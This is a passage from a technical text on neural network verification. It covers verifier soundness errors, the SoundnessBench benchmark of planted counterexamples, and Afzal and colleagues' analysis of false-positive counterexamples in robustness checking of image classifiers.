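Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong proofs to rounding, but the proofs could also be wrong because a verifier accepted a bound of zero as proof. A violation requires the network's second output to be zero or less, and this output is positive at every input whose coordinates are not all 0 or 1. Because the output changes continuously, it must be exactly 0 at any violation. The margin there is then also 0, so such a verifier would be wrong even without rounding errors. The experiment does not separate the two causes.

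JET's guarantee applies to the exact network. Szász and colleagues' proof applies to outward-rounded intervals, so a network that JET proves safe could still be unsafe when deployed.

### Counterexamples planted in advance

A tester who already knows a violation can detect a wrong proof more easily. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) train small networks to contain violations that attacks do not find. For each network, they generate 20 random inputs with random labels and draw a box around each one. In ten of the boxes, they choose a random point near the edge and give it the wrong label.

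The training loss has two parts. One rewards the network for giving the wrong label at each planted point, but only until that label's score leads by 0.01, because attacks find larger leads more easily. The other is adversarial training with PGD. Training only on the newest inputs that PGD found kept undoing earlier progress, so Zhou and colleagues trained on the inputs it found over the last 300 passes through the data.

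After training, they ran much stronger attacks, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the planted problems where no attack found a counterexample. The benchmark has 26 networks and 260 planted points. All 260 points became real violations, and the attacks found no counterexample in 206 cases.

The violations are hard to find because they lie very close to inputs that the network classifies correctly. On one network, where each input could change by up to 0.5, the average distance from a planted point to a correctly classified input was 0.00026. This distance is far larger than the rounding error of a 32-bit number of this size, so these are not the borderline cases that caused problems at VNN-COMP.

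The table shows how many of these false properties each verifier claimed to prove.

| Verifier | Wrong proofs | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh and vision transformers |
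| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou do not support the vision transformers, so they had fewer verification problems to solve. The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the bound-propagation library that both use. An average-pooling layer replaces each window of values with its mean, and the library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues reported it. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how their tool interacted with Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

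Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the library's bug, because both claimed proofs on the same networks. Agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence when they share code. VNN-COMP relies heavily on comparisons between tools. In 2025 it did not treat the known answers to planted problems as ground truth, so a tool that wrongly claimed a proof could avoid the penalty if no other tool found the violation. Kaulen and colleagues said the organisers would explore using the known answers.

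SoundnessBench also shows why a failed search is not, by itself, evidence of safety. If an attack finds 90% of the violations on some kind of problem, its failure cuts the odds of a violation to a tenth. But if it finds none, as with these 206 planted problems, its failure leaves the odds unchanged. For an unfamiliar network, nobody knows which case applies, however many restarts the attack had. Splitting can find violations that attacks miss. On the two sigmoid networks, α,β-CROWN refuted four of the 11 planted problems when it split inputs (65% when averaged over the two networks) and none when it split neurons.

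A long list of spurious candidates is not reassuring either, because the candidates often lie where the relaxation is loosest, as in Network B, and so are not a fair sample of the box. If a thousand candidates are all spurious, this shows only that those thousand inputs are safe.

SobolBox, the tool with the most errors in VNN-COMP 2025, samples inputs and improves the most extreme ones by local search. If it finds no violation, it can report that the property holds. With no tolerance, the organisers accepted 1,122 of these reports, but for many problems, acceptance means only that no other tool produced a valid counterexample.

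### When a person agrees with the network

A counterexample can pass every numerical check and still not show a mistake that matters. For example, a handwritten 0 may already look a little like a 6, and a small change can make it look more like one. If the network then classifies it as a 6, it violates the usual robustness property, although a person might also read it as a 6.

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, call such cases false positives. Their definition uses an oracle O, which stands for a domain expert and gives each image the set of labels it could reasonably have. If N(x′) is the network's label for a counterexample x′, then:

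$$\text{false positive: } N(x') \in O(x') \qquad\qquad \text{true positive: } N(x') \notin O(x')$$

With a false positive in Afzal and colleagues' sense, the real network does break the property, so running the network won't reveal the problem as it would for a spurious counterexample. Only a judgement about the image can reveal it, and the remedy is to change the property.

Afzal and colleagues used an ensemble of other neural networks in place of the oracle, because people could not judge thousands of images. The ensemble had nine classifiers for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10, and a label was accepted if about 30% of the dataset's classifiers chose it. They then ran α,β-CROWN on three networks for each dataset and applied this test to the counterexamples. For one network from each dataset, they also checked the ensemble's decisions by eye.

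| | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the ensemble | 48 (6.9%) | 12 (2.0%) |
| False positives after the manual check | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The percentages here come from the paper's counts. The paper gives 12.86% for the manual check on MNIST, which does not match those counts. It also presents the ensemble's rates of 6.9% and 1.95% as results for the two datasets, but they match only these two networks. Across all the networks, the rates are 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10. The ensemble was a poor substitute for a person, since it recognised only 35 of the 79 false positives on the MNIST network.

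Afzal and colleagues then changed the property so that the network could give any label the ensemble accepted for the original image. On the same MNIST network, false positives, again judged by eye, fell from 79 to 22. They conclude that standard robustness is too strict and can stop a verifier from approving a network that an expert would trust.

The counts support this conclusion for only a few images. Under the new property, α,β-CROWN proved 307 of the 993 images robust, compared with 294 before, so proofs replaced only 13 of the 57 false positives that disappeared. The number of true positives rose by the other 44, which means the verifier found a clearer mistake elsewhere in the box. For those images, the first counterexample was poor, but the verifier was right that the network was not robust.

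The new property can also be too lenient. If the ensemble accepts both 1 and 7 for the original image, the property allows the network to answer 1 anywhere in the box, even for a changed image that a person would read only as a 7. Asking the oracle about every changed image would avoid this, but a box contains too many images to judge.
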